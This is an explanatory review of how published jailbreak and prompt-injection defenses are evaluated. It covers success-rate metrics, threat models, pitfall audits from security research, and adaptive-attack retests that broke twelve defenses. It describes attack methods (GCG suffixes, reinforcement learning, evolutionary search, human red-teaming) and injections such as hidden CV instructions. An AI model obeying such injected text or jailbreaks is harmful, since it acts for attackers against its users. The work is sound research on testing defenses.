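# Common Methodological Flaws in Published Evaluations of Jailbreak Defenses

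## What a jailbreak defense is and how one is tested

Developers train large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to refuse certain requests, such as explaining how to build a weapon or writing malware. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce content its developer meant it to refuse. The user might present the request as fiction, translate it into a language that the safety training barely covered, or add a string of nonsense that a search program found by trial and error. A jailbreak defense is anything a developer puts in place to make such inputs fail.

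Researchers have published many jailbreak defenses since 2023, often with tests in which almost no attacks succeeded. When other researchers retested some of these defenses, their attacks succeeded most of the time. Both results can come from honest work because they depend on how the tests are built.

### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

A prompt injection is an instruction that a third party hides in data a model reads, to redirect the model against its user's wishes. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 blog post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score CVs. A candidate hides text in their CV telling the model to approve it, and the model may follow that instruction. The attack works because the model receives its instructions and data as one sequence of text, with no firm boundary between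 them.

In a jailbreak the user is the attacker, while in a prompt injection the user is usually the victim. The US standards agency NIST (2025) uses this distinction to separate jailbreaks from what it calls indirect prompt injections, though it also describes "direct" injections that come from the user. *SoK*, a survey of injection techniques by Damianakis and Psounis (2026), instead defines a jailbreak by its goal and an injection by its mechanism, and the two categories overlap without either containing the other. Under these definitions, getting a shop's support bot to recommend a competitor is an injection that breaks only the shop's rules, and coaxing forbidden content out of a model that has no other instructions to override is purely a jailbreak. Everyday usage is looser, and the software developer Willison (2024) complained of people who say "prompt injection" when they mean jailbreaking.

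Papers often test defenses against both jailbreaks and prompt injections because the defenses are much the same. A classifier that looks for suspicious text can look for either kind, and some developers train theirs on a mixture of the two. Attackers can also use the same search methods for both. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) used the same few methods to retest twelve defenses, some built for jailbreaks and some for injections. *SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a survey of jailbreak filters, also ran such filters against prompt injections to see how well they protected against those. A defense's score against one kind of attack doesn't carry over to the other, because a jailbreak succeeds when the model writes something harmful, while an injection succeeds when the model does what a third party wants, which might be sending an email that looks harmless.

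### The main kinds of defense

The easiest defense to implement is a reminder to refuse harmful requests, which the developer adds to the system prompt (the standing instructions a model reads before the user's message). People write some of these reminders by hand, as in the Self-Reminder method, while the RPO method uses a program to search for the wording that best resists a collection of earlier attacks.

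Further training changes the model itself. The developer generates attacks, pairs them with the desired behavior, and trains the model on these examples, hoping it will also resist attacks it has not seen. This adds almost no computation to each answer, but Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) note in *SoK*, a survey of jailbreak attacks and defenses, that the training must be repeated for every new model.

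Filters check what goes into or comes out of a model without changing the model itself. If a filter flags a prompt or an answer, the user gets a stock refusal. Some filters are simple, such as a perplexity filter, which measures how improbable a text is as ordinary language and so catches gibberish. Most newer filters use a trained classifier or a second language model.

The fourth kind of defense looks for patterns that distinguish attacks in the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. For example, the detector in *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) takes one score from the model's state on the prompt side and one from the response side, and combines them under a joint threshold. Such detectors need access to the model's activations, so they suit the company that runs the model better than its customers.

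"Detector" is the usual word for any classifier, internal or external, that labels a prompt or an answer as an attack or as benign. Companies can stack several defenses so that an attack has to beat all of them at once. However, NIST warns that a detector built on a language model may fail on the same inputs as the model it guards, which would make stacking less effective.

### The steps of an evaluation

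Testing a defense starts with a list of requests that the model should refuse. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) compares attacks rather than defenses, but its set-up is typical. It uses 50 requests from a version of AdvBench, a public collection, from which earlier researchers had removed near-duplicates. This list is worth checking before anything else, because some of the requests may not be harmful. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examines ten "harmful" political requests from another well-known study and finds that one clearly broke the developer's policy, seven were borderline and two were plainly fine.

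Attacks are methods for disguising the harmful requests used in a test. Nguyen and colleagues used eight, including translation, fictional framing, persuasion and Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), a 2023 method that searches for a suffix to add to the request and has become a standard test. A team can also reuse a static attack set, a fixed list of known attack prompts made without regard to the defense being tested. A more demanding option is an adaptive attack, which is designed or optimized against that particular defense.

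The team testing a defense sends the attack prompts to the model with and without the defense, to measure what the defense contributed. Sending the harmful requests without a jailbreak is also useful, because a model may answer some of them anyway. In tests by Nguyen and colleagues, a language model scored 24% of the open model Vicuna-7B's answers to these requests as harmful, while a trained classifier scored only 4% that way.

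A judge is the person or program that decides whether an answer counts as harmful. It may be a human reader, a list of refusal phrases whose absence counts as a successful attack, a trained classifier, or a language model with written criteria. In Xu and colleagues' formal setup, the judge compares the answer with the original request, not the disguised prompt, because the disguise may hide what the attacker wanted. Judges disagree, sometimes widely. One of the eight attacks had a success rate of 96.0% when judged by a list of refusal phrases and 2.7% when judged by a language model.

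**Attack success rate.** The headline number is the attack success rate, or ASR:

ASR = harmful requests that yield an answer judged harmful ÷ all harmful requests tried

The name misleads a little. As Chouldechova and colleagues stress, the rate usually counts the attacker's goals, and a goal counts as met if any one of several attempts works. (Some papers do count single attempts, so the definition needs checking each time.) The number of attempts allowed therefore matters a great deal. If each independent attempt on a request works with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is

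1 − (1 − p)^K

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, at least one of 90 attempts will succeed about 60% of the time, with the same attack and model. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a published comparison in which a new attack scored 89% and GCG scored 31%, but the new attack's answer was picked from 392 answers per request, while GCG produced only one.

Some defense papers convert the ASR into a defense success rate. In Xu and colleagues' version, this is the fraction of the original ASR that the defense removes: (ASR without the defense − ASR with it) ÷ ASR without it.

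**Detector rates.** For a defense that flags inputs, two further numbers describe the flagging itself. The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of attacks that the detector flags, and the false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of benign inputs that it wrongly flags:

TPR = attacks flagged ÷ all attacks

FPR = benign inputs flagged ÷ all benign inputs

The same pair describes a judge, whose FPR is the share of harmless answers it wrongly calls harmful.

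A model that refuses everything has an ASR of zero, so the team also has to measure lost capability and over-refusal, which means refusing or blocking harmless requests. The undefended model is again the baseline. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026), a study of encoded prompts, gives the example of a model that refuses 99% of the harmless ones. That rate is disastrous if the model refuses 10% of the same prompts in plain text, but unremarkable if it already refuses 95% of them.

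The choice of harmless prompts matters about as much as the choice of attacks. *Beyond the Prompt* reports that Self-Reminder and RPO each refused less than 1% of ordinary science, mathematics and coding problems on average. On XSTest, a set of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, such as how to "kill" a computer process, Self-Reminder refused about 8 percentage points more than the undefended model and RPO about 16 points more. A paper that tested only the ordinary problems would have reported almost no refusals of harmless prompts.

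Papers also differ on what counts as a refusal. *DoubtProbe* (2026) counts a harmless prompt against the defense only if the final output is a refusal, so a cautious but helpful answer does not count. Lost capability is easier to define. It is the difference between the model's scores on standard tasks with and without the defense. Careful papers also report the added delay and computation.

The better recent papers report both how well a defense blocks jailbreaks and how often it makes the model refuse harmless requests, known as over-refusal. *TERM* (2026) plots defense success against over-refusal for three models, each tested with no defense, with each of seven existing defenses, and with the paper's own method. Its own method does best on both measures for all three models, as is often the case in papers that propose a defense.

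Suppose a team places a filter in front of a model and makes one attack attempt on each of 100 harmful requests. Without the filter, the judge finds 60 harmful answers, an ASR of 60%. With the filter in place, it flags 85 of the 100 attack prompts, a TPR of 85%. The other 15 reach the model, which refuses nine and answers six, so the ASR falls to 6%. By the formula above, the defense success rate is 90%. The team then sends 500 harmless prompts. The filter blocks ten of them, an FPR of 2%, and the model refuses another five, so over-refusal for the whole system is 3%. The filter missed 15% of the attacks, but only 6% produced harmful answers, and a reader who sees just one of these figures could easily mistake it for the other.

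### What the attacker knows and can do

A defense's test results mean little without a threat model, which is a statement of what the attacker knows, what they can access, and what resources they have. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) treat the threat model as part of the defense in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a guide written when most such research concerned image classifiers. If a paper doesn't specify which attackers its defense is meant to stop, a successful attack can either be dismissed as out of scope or be counted as refuting the defense, and readers have no basis for deciding which.

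Nasr and colleagues distinguish three levels of access. A white-box attacker has full access to the model, including its parameters, its internal states, and the gradients that show how a small change of input would shift the output. GCG in its usual form needs this access. A black-box attacker with scores can only send inputs, but gets back the result along with the probabilities the model assigned or a detector's confidence. These scores greatly help a search program because they show whether a failed attempt came close. A text-only black-box attacker sees just the final answer, like an ordinary chatbot user.

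The third level is often the realistic one for a commercial model, but an attacker can also develop a suffix on an openly available model and then try it on a closed one. NIST notes that such suffixes sometimes carry over. Carlini and colleagues also insist on assuming that the attacker knows how the defense works, a rule from nineteenth-century cryptography known as Kerckhoffs' principle. Because designs leak, the defender can't rely on keeping the design secret, but may keep a small secret, such as a random number drawn afresh each time, if it is easy to replace and hard to extract by querying the system.

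People disagree more about the attacker's budget. Nasr and colleagues grant the attacker plenty of computing power, arguing that a defense is not secure in the cryptographic sense if a cluster of processors can break it in 24 hours. But most people who try to jailbreak a chatbot probably have no cluster, and a defense that stops them still seems worth having, as long as the paper claims only to stop attackers like them.

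### Why a low success rate has two explanations

Most measurements in machine learning are averages. For example, researchers estimate how often a model gets arithmetic wrong by testing it on a sample of a few hundred problems. A security claim concerns the worst case, because an attacker searches for an input that works and then reuses it. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails on one in a billion random inputs. A test with a million random inputs has just under a 0.1% chance of catching a failure, but an adversary who searches for failures may find one directly. Carlini and colleagues call robustness a "negative goal" because the defender has to show that no attack within the threat model succeeds.

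No experiment can try every attack. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (2018) describes a test with any fixed attacker as a stand-in for the worst case. Such a test is only as good as the attacker's ability to find a working input where one exists. An attack success rate (ASR) of 2% is therefore not enough to tell whether the defense is strong or the attack was weak.

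Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, show how much the measured ASR can depend on whether the attack takes the defense into account. They put a perplexity filter on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, and attacked it with a descendant of GCG on 50 AdvBench requests. With a limit of 100 search steps, the ASR was 8.0% when the search optimized its suffixes against the bare model and 88.0% when it optimized them against the model and filter together. Raising the limit to 500 steps in the second test brought the ASR to 99.3%. A paper that ran only the first test could have reported a 92% block rate in good faith.

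An attack can also be weak by accident. In another of their runs, the search split the text into tokens (the word fragments a model reads) slightly differently from how the model split it during the test. That mismatch alone lowered the ASR from 88.0% to 9.3%, which would have looked like a robust defense to an outside observer.

A failed attack therefore gives an upper limit on a defense's robustness, and stronger attacks lower that limit. For the defenses without randomness that Chen and colleagues tested, the limit fell to nearly zero. Defenses that randomly alter the input before the model reads it withstood the same attack on at least 60% of the requests, but Chen and colleagues do not take this as evidence of real robustness. They argue that randomness disrupts the attack's search, which then misses inputs that would work.

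For defenses of that sort, one can also establish a lower bound on robustness by proving mathematically that no change up to a certain size will succeed. Chen and colleagues obtained a modest guarantee for a safety detector built on Llama-3-8B, with random token replacement as the defense. It covers an average of about six changed tokens in a suffix, while the attack they ran used suffixes of twenty tokens.

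## The pitfalls security researchers had already catalogued

Security researchers were training programs to detect malware and network intrusions long before chatbot jailbreaks existed, and these programs often performed worse in practice than in published results. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2022) lists ten pitfalls that can make such a system look better than it is. The list applies fairly directly to jailbreak defenses, since a classifier that flags attack prompts is much like one that flags malware.

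Arp and colleagues also checked 30 published papers for these pitfalls. The last column below gives the share of papers in which the pitfall was present in every experiment and not remedied. These figures come from a shorter version of their work, *Pitfalls in Machine Learning for Computer Security* (2024).

| Pitfall | What goes wrong | Papers fully affected |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling bias | The data doesn't represent what the system will meet in use | 60% |
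| Label inaccuracy | Some of the labels that count as the truth are wrong or unstable | 10% |
| Data snooping | The system learns from information it would not have in practice | 57% |
| Spurious correlations | The system learns accidents of the dataset instead of the task | 20% |
| Biased parameter selection | The researchers tune the system's settings on the test data | 10% |
| Inappropriate baseline | The paper leaves out simpler or existing methods that it should have to beat | 20% |
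| Inappropriate performance measures | The reported numbers hide something that matters in use, such as false alarms | 33% |
| Base-rate fallacy | The authors interpret their results without allowing for how rare attacks are | 10% |
| Lab-only evaluation | The researchers test only in the laboratory and don't discuss practical limits | 47% |
| Inappropriate threat model | The paper ignores attacks on the learning system itself | 17% |

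### Learning the wrong thing from the data

Real attacks are hard to collect, so researchers often combine data from several sources. This causes sampling bias when the attacks come from one place and the harmless examples from another. Arp and colleagues demonstrate this with AndroZoo, a public collection of more than 11 million Android apps. An app drawn at random from it has roughly an 80% chance of coming from Google Play, the official store. If the draw is limited to apps that about ten or more virus scanners flag, the app has a 70% chance of coming from a Chinese app store. A researcher who samples without checking origins will therefore collect mostly harmless apps from Google Play and malware from Chinese app stores.

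To measure the effect, they built two datasets around the same 10,000 harmless apps from Google Play. They added 1,000 malicious apps from two Chinese stores to the first dataset and 1,000 from Google Play to the second. They then trained a simple classifier on each dataset, using the features of a published malware detector called Drebin. The classifier caught 96.4% of the malware in the first dataset and 84.6% in the second. With the features of another detector, Opseqs, it caught 88.3% and 73.4%. One of the five features that most strongly marked an app as harmless was the web address play.google.com, so the classifier had partly learned to tell the stores apart.

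The web address is a spurious correlation, a feature that predicts the label in a particular dataset but has nothing to do with what the system should detect. Such features can account for a large part of a result. Two programs that identify the author of source code had scored well on entries to a Google programming contest, in which most competitors paste a personal template into every solution. When Arp and colleagues stripped the unused code from the test files, accuracy fell by 48%. Retraining the programs on stripped files reduced the drops to 6% and 7%. The programs could learn coding style, but the original dataset had allowed them to rely on the templates.

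Data snooping is harder to spot because it takes several forms. A team may use the test data in preparatory work, such as choosing features on the whole dataset before splitting it. It may ignore dates and train a detector on malware newer than the test samples. Or it may clean the data using knowledge nobody has in practice, for example by dropping apps that only a few virus scanners flag, which are probably the hard cases. Tuning a detection threshold on the test set is a related mistake, which Arp and colleagues list separately as biased parameter selection.

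Security researchers also list a form of data snooping that can happen even when training and test files are kept separate. Once a public dataset is well known, researchers design new methods with its quirks in mind, so some knowledge of the test leaks into the methods. This is a worry for AdvBench, which many jailbreak papers use.

### Baselines and measures

VulDeePecker is a neural network that classifies snippets of source code as vulnerable or safe. Arp and colleagues trained it on 39,757 snippets from its developers' own dataset, then scored how much each token contributed to a classification. Brackets, commas and placeholders for numbers, often the sizes of memory buffers, ranked among the most important tokens. Some buffer sizes occurred almost only in safe code. For instance, 115 of the 116 buffers of size 32 were in snippets without a vulnerability.

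If the network was only combining accidents like these, a much simpler model should do as well. Arp and colleagues trained a linear classifier on runs of three tokens, without information about their order. With the false-positive rate set at 2.9%, it found 96.3% of the vulnerabilities and VulDeePecker found 81.8%. The linear model was also 18 times smaller. The choice of baseline matters because comparing a new network only with similar networks can't show whether a simpler model does better.

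The comparison also shows how AUROC, a popular performance measure, can mislead. AUROC measures how well a detector ranks attacks above harmless inputs, averaged over all thresholds, on a scale from 0.5 (chance) to 1 (perfect). VulDeePecker and the linear model had nearly equal scores (0.984 and 0.986), but VulDeePecker missed about five times as many vulnerabilities at the one threshold where Arp and colleagues compared them.

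Accuracy, the share of all inputs that a system labels correctly, can be even more misleading. In the Android experiment, Drebin's accuracy fell only from 99.4% to 98.0% between the two datasets, while the number of malware apps it missed rose from 36 to 154 in every 1,000. Harmless apps outnumbered malware ten to one, so a classifier that labelled every app harmless would have been 91% accurate.

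A weak baseline can hide that a test was too easy. Kitsune, an intrusion detector, computes 115 features for each network packet and feeds them through 13 small neural networks. Arp and colleagues compared it with a rule that counts packets over ten seconds and raises an alarm if the count is unusual. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the rule caught 99.6% of the attack traffic and Kitsune caught 88.2%. The rule did better because the recorded attack was so conspicuous, and results on a dataset like that can't justify a complicated detector.

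Even well-chosen measures can mislead a reader who forgets how rare attacks are. This is the base-rate fallacy. The quantity at stake is precision, the share of a detector's alarms that are real attacks:

precision = (TPR × share of attacks) ÷ (TPR × share of attacks + FPR × share of benign inputs)

A detector with a true-positive rate of 99% and a false-positive rate of 1% has a precision of 99% in a test with as many attacks as harmless inputs. Arp and colleagues point out that with 100 harmless inputs for every attack, the same detector raises 100 false alarms for every 99 true ones, so about half its alarms are false. With 10,000 harmless inputs for every attack, precision drops to about 1%. The detector's true-positive and false-positive rates are the same in all three cases.

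### Attackers who know about the defense

The last pitfall Arp and colleagues describe is an inappropriate threat model, which covers papers that ignore attacks on the learning system itself. A malware author can study a detector and change the malware until it evades detection, or slip misleading examples into the training data. They argue that researchers should in most cases test against adaptive attacks, with white-box access where possible.

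Jailbreak defense papers necessarily consider attackers, but they can still make a subtler version of this mistake by testing only attacks that nobody adapted to the defense. Nasr and colleagues consider this so common that they call adaptive evaluation of language-model defenses "strictly *worse*" than it was in adversarial machine learning a decade ago. Advice to use adaptive attacks was already available in a 2019 guide by Carlini and colleagues, which *Dos and Don'ts* cites on this point.

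### How common the pitfalls were

The 30 papers appeared between 2011 and 2020 at the four leading security conferences and covered topics from malware to online scams. Two reviewers read each paper independently, then discussed it in front of a third, who could settle disputes. When in doubt, they decided in the paper's favor. The two reviewers' agreement before these discussions was high, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.83, where 1 is perfect agreement.

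Every paper had at least three of the ten pitfalls. Sampling bias was at least partly present in 90% of them and data snooping in 73%. Inappropriate threat models, lab-only evaluations and inappropriate performance measures each at least partly affected more than half. The papers acknowledged the problem in only 22% of instances. Arp and colleagues chose the papers as representative examples rather than at random, so the percentages are rough guides to the field. They do show that papers with these problems passed peer review at the best venues.

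Arp and colleagues then wrote to 135 authors whose papers they had reviewed, and 49 replied, covering 13 of the 30 papers. All of them agreed that their own paper might suffer from at least one pitfall, and on average they named 2.77. Asked about security papers in general, 92% said that lab-only evaluations were frequent and 77% said the same of the base-rate fallacy. Opinions differed more on how easy the pitfalls are to avoid. Some 62% thought that researchers could easily avoid inappropriate performance measures, while 44% had no view on data snooping. The respondents' unanimity about their own papers is striking, although people who reply to such a survey may be more self-critical than those who don't.

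### A second list for language models

Researchers in other areas have since drawn up their own lists of pitfalls. *The Pitfalls of Deep Reinforcement Learning for Cybersecurity* (2026), for example, checks 66 papers for 11 pitfalls. The list closest to jailbreak defenses is in *Chasing Shadows* (Evertz, Risse et al., 2026), a study of security research with language models. Arp and two other *Dos and Don'ts* authors took part in it.

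They searched eight leading security and software engineering conferences for papers from 2023 and 2024 in which a language model was essential, and found 72. Fifteen researchers reviewed the papers, again with two to a paper. The right-hand column gives the number of papers in which the reviewers judged each pitfall fully present.

| Pitfall | What goes wrong | Papers (of 72) |
|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | The researchers train on internet data without checking for planted content | 3 |
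| Label inaccuracy | A language model supplies labels or verdicts that nobody validates | 8 |
| Data leakage | The model has seen test data, or other data it would not have in practice | 15 |
| Model collapse | The researchers train a model on text that language models generated, which can degrade it | 10 |
| Spurious correlations | The model relies on features unrelated to the task | 4 |
| Context truncation | The input is too long for the model, which sees only part of it | 14 |
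| Prompt sensitivity | The researchers use one fixed or vague prompt, though wording affects results | 13 |
| Surrogate fallacy | The paper extends findings from the models tested to others | 14 |
| Model ambiguity | The paper does not identify its models precisely | 53 |

All 72 papers had at least one pitfall, fully or partly, but this is less damning than the earlier study's result because much of it comes from model ambiguity, which affected 62 papers to some degree. Under the reviewers' instructions, printed in an extended version of *Chasing Shadows* (2025), a paper has this pitfall if it omits even one identifying detail, such as the exact version of the model. Omitting the version makes a result hard to reproduce but doesn't make it too favorable. However, in experiments by Evertz and colleagues, attack success rates did vary between versions of the same model.

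The figure for data leakage should also be read with care. Besides the 15 papers in the table, the reviewers marked five as partly affected and 27 as likely affected, the latter mostly because the test data could have been in a model's training data. Leakage can inflate a score. When Evertz and colleagues added a fifth of the test data to a model's training data, its F1 score, which combines precision with the share of cases found, rose by 0.08 to 0.11. But when they tested seven existing models for leakage of a well-known set of software vulnerabilities, none could complete any of 100 functions or 100 developers' notes from it. Some of the 27 papers may therefore be unaffected. The reviewers also agreed much less about leakage (0.28, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect) than about label inaccuracy (0.72).

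Across all nine pitfalls, the papers discussed only 15.7% of the instances that the reviewers judged at least likely. They discussed label inaccuracy most often, in nine of 15 cases. No paper mentioned model ambiguity as a problem.

The two groups of papers closest to the subject of jailbreaks averaged a little under two fully present pitfalls per paper, out of nine. The average was 19.9% of the pitfalls for the 24 papers on the security of language models and 19.8% for the 14 on the safety of generative AI. Papers on repairing software vulnerabilities did worse, at 27.8%, and papers on fuzzing (finding bugs by feeding programs unexpected inputs) did best, at 15.3%.

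### The same pitfalls in jailbreak defense papers

Neither study measured jailbreak defense papers as a group. The papers that Arp and colleagues reviewed date from before such defenses existed. Judging by their titles, few if any of the 38 security and safety papers in *Chasing Shadows* propose one. Several present jailbreak attacks, while others deal with backdoors, watermarks or hate speech. The 90% figure for sampling bias, like every other figure from the two studies, therefore shouldn't be quoted as a rate for jailbreak defenses.

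Xu and colleagues found that 20 of 28 studies evaluated jailbreak attacks by success rate alone, though this was not a count of defense papers. *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol* (2026) draws on the list by Arp and colleagues to audit six published systems that address prompt injection, a related problem. Only three report a usable false-positive rate, and each measures it under different conditions.

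Individual papers show how the pitfalls arise from ordinary choices. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026) presents a detector that reads a model's internal activations. Its evaluation is more thorough than many, with an adaptive version of GCG and harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. But it uses equal numbers of harmless and jailbreak prompts, builds every attack from AdvBench, and tests two 7-billion-parameter models from 2023. Each of these choices makes the work easier to compare with earlier papers but limits what readers can conclude from the results about a chatbot with real users.

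*Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) offers evidence on both baselines and the surrogate fallacy. It tested four practical defenses on two models, and a plain self-reminder worked best, so a paper that proposes a more elaborate defense should include a self-reminder in its comparison. Another of the four, which paraphrases the user's prompt, cut the attack success rate from 45% to 5% on Llama-3.1-8B, but on Mistral-7B the rate was 60% with the defense and 50% without it. These figures rest on a provisional, rule-based judge, but such a large difference between the models is a good reason not to assume that a defense that works on one model will work on another.

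The table below applies the relevant pitfalls from both lists to evaluations of jailbreak defenses. It leaves out data poisoning and model collapse, which concern training a model more than testing a defense.

| Pitfall | List | Form it takes in a jailbreak defense paper |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling bias | Arp | The attacks all come from one public collection or from the defense's own authors, or the harmless prompts are easier than those of real users |
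| Label inaccuracy | Both | A phrase list or language model judges which answers are harmful, and nobody checks a sample by hand |
| Data snooping or leakage | Both | The authors develop the defense on the same attacks, or close relatives of them, that they use to test it |
| Spurious correlations | Both | The detector tells two datasets apart by length, format or topic, and would miss an attack that looked like an ordinary prompt |
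| Biased parameter selection | Arp | The authors choose the detection threshold that gives the best result on the test prompts |
| Inappropriate baseline | Arp | The comparison omits a self-reminder, a simple classifier or the best existing defense |
| Inappropriate performance measures | Arp | The paper reports only ASR, accuracy or AUROC, with no over-refusal or false-positive rate |
| Base-rate fallacy | Arp | Half the test prompts are attacks, and the paper presents the resulting precision as what a deployed system would achieve |
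| Lab-only evaluation | Arp | The authors test small, old models on single prompts, and never try the defense on real traffic |
| Inappropriate threat model | Arp | The authors use a static attack set, or run a standard attack without adapting it to the defense |
| Context truncation | Evertz | The detector or judge reads only the start of a long prompt or answer |
| Prompt sensitivity | Evertz | The authors test the defense with one generic system prompt |
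| Surrogate fallacy | Evertz | The paper claims to protect language models in general after tests on one or two small ones |
| Model ambiguity | Evertz | The paper names a model but not its exact version or settings, so nobody can repeat the test |

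## Twelve defenses retested with adaptive attacks

Researchers who worked on image classifiers learned years ago that passing a test with attacks not adapted to a defense is weak evidence that it works. A change too small for a person to notice can make a classifier mislabel a picture. Many papers proposed defenses against these altered pictures, called adversarial examples, and other researchers soon broke most of those defenses. Some of the same researchers have since retested defenses for language models, with similar results.

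### How adaptive attacks became the expected test

The usual attack on an image classifier uses the gradient to change the picture step by step in the direction that most increases the classifier's error. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defenses from that year's ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. Seven of them worked by making the gradient useless, for instance by adding a processing step that has no gradient or altering each picture at random. This kept the attack from finding pictures that fooled the classifier, but such pictures still existed. By approximating the missing gradients and averaging over the randomness, Athalye and colleagues broke six of the seven defenses completely and the other partly, under the threat models from the original papers.

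Adversarial training was the strongest of the nine defenses. It trains the classifier on new attacks generated against it as it learns. The classifier kept 47% accuracy on attacked images.

Adaptive attacks then became the norm. Almost no defense papers included one in 2017, about a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020, according to *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020). The researchers picked thirteen recent defenses from leading conferences to see whether better tests had produced better defenses, and circumvented all thirteen. Most of the defenses did not improve robustness. Many of the defense papers had reused an attack that broke an earlier defense without working out how to adapt it to the new one. Twelve of the thirteen defense teams acknowledged that the new attacks worked, and the other team didn't reply.

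Tramèr and colleagues needed no new techniques for this, so they blamed the evaluation method rather than a lack of tools. The problem has persisted. Carlini (2024), in *yet another broken defense*, describes a bug in the evaluation code for an image defense accepted at a top security conference. Changing one line cut the defended model's accuracy to 0%. Its developers added a new component, and another one-line change broke that too.

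Nasr and colleagues, including Carlini and Tramèr, argue that researchers working on language models dropped even this imperfect standard. Most papers use a fixed set of attacks, or run a generic attack such as GCG with little compute and no changes. One reason is that automatic attacks on text are slow. With standard settings, GCG takes 500 steps of 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries, to find one twenty-token suffix. Skilled people often do better by trial and error, but they are expensive to hire.

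### How the retest worked

Nasr and colleagues, whose work USENIX Security accepted for its 2026 conference, took twelve published defenses and attacked each with one or two of four methods. All four run the same loop. The attacker proposes some inputs, scores how close each came to succeeding, keeps the promising ones and uses them to make the next proposals. The methods differ in who or what does the proposing:

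- **Gradients.** The program uses the model's internals to choose which tokens to change. Nasr and colleagues consider this unreliable for text and used it only on RPO, the defense that searches for a protective system prompt.
- **Reinforcement learning.** A second language model proposes attacks, and training adjusts its parameters to favor whatever scored well. It also received the methods section of the paper that proposed the defense.
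- **Search.** A language model rewrites earlier attempts, in a process modelled on evolution, and another model grades the results from 1 to 10. Each attack could make up to 800 attempts.
- **People.** More than 500 participants competed for $20,000 in prizes. They could watch what the target model did in response to each attempt, but the organizers didn't tell them which defenses were running.

The adaptation therefore comes mostly from feedback. Tramèr and colleagues argued in 2020 that nobody can automate an adaptive attack, because each defense needs its own analysis. The later work only partly overturns this claim. Its search and learning programs are general, but people still chose which program to run on which defense and wrote a separate scoring rule for most of the defenses attacked with reinforcement learning. They also checked every successful attack by hand, because such programs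 can learn to exploit the score.

### The results

Nasr and colleagues ran the search attack against eight of the twelve defenses on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an AI assistant handles tasks such as email and travel bookings using data that contains hidden instructions meant to divert it. They used 80 combinations of a user's task and an attacker's goal. The static attack is a standard template that comes with AgentDojo. The first two columns of figures in the table are for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, except in the row for Meta-SecAlign, which is itself a retrained Llama 3.3 70B model. The last column gives the search attack's ASR with OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini as the defended model.

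| Group | Defense | Static ASR | Adaptive ASR | Adaptive ASR, GPT-5 Mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Undefended model | 30% | 100% | 75% |
| Prompting | Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 47% |
| Prompting | Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 69% |
| Training on known attacks | Meta-SecAlign | 5% | 96% | n/a |
| Filter | Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 81% |
| Filter | PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 75% |
| Filter | Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 56% |
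| Filter | PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 49% |
| Secret knowledge | MELON | 0% | 89% | 71% |

The static attack template never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, with or without any of the defenses. Testing a defense on that model with that template would therefore have produced a perfect score whether or not the defense worked. The adaptive attack succeeded on 75% of the same tasks when the model had no added defense.

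**Prompting.** Spotlighting marks untrusted data with special delimiters so the model can tell it apart from instructions, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after that data. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, Spotlighting barely helped even against the static attack. The lowest static attack success rate Nasr and colleagues measured with Spotlighting, 1%, came from running it on top of Meta-SecAlign, which alone held the rate to 5%. They tested RPO against jailbreaks on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests. Reinforcement learning attacks succeeded on 98% of the requests and gradient-based attacks on 96%.

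**Training on known attacks.** In *Meta-SecAlign*, Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) trained a model to ignore instructions in a part of the input reserved for untrusted data. They report a static ASR of 1.9% on AgentDojo, but the search attack raised it to 96%. StruQ, an earlier defense built on the same idea, failed in every case tested, often because the attacking model had learned to imitate system-level instructions. Reinforcement learning also reached 100% ASR against Circuit Breakers, a jailbreak defense.

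The search program used to attack the four filters received each filter's verdict and confidence score, an advantage many real attackers lack. PIGuard did best, but with it in place Gemini 2.5 Pro completed only 39% of ordinary AgentDojo tasks, compared with 74% without it. Protect AI caused the same loss and stopped far fewer attacks. Many of the successful injections looked like routine office notes, so a filter can hardly block them without also blocking real notes.

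**Secret knowledge.** MELON runs the model twice, the second time with the user's request replaced by a harmless one. If the model takes the same action both times, the data it read must have prompted the action, and MELON raises an alarm. On Llama 3.3 70B, the search attack succeeded 76% of the time without information about MELON and 95% of the time when the attacking program was given a description of how MELON works. Hiding the design therefore lowered the success rate by about 19 percentage points, but MELON's design is public. Data Sentinel hides a secret key in a test prompt and checks whether the model can still repeat it after reading the data. The reinforcement-learning attack got past this check every time and made the model do the attacker's task with over 80% accuracy, about the same as without the defense.

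### People compared with automated search

People and the search program attacked the same defense and model in 29 scenarios. At least one person succeeded in every scenario, while the program succeeded in 69%. This comparison greatly overstates how well individual people did, because up to several hundred tried each scenario and the program had one run. Only three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the program.

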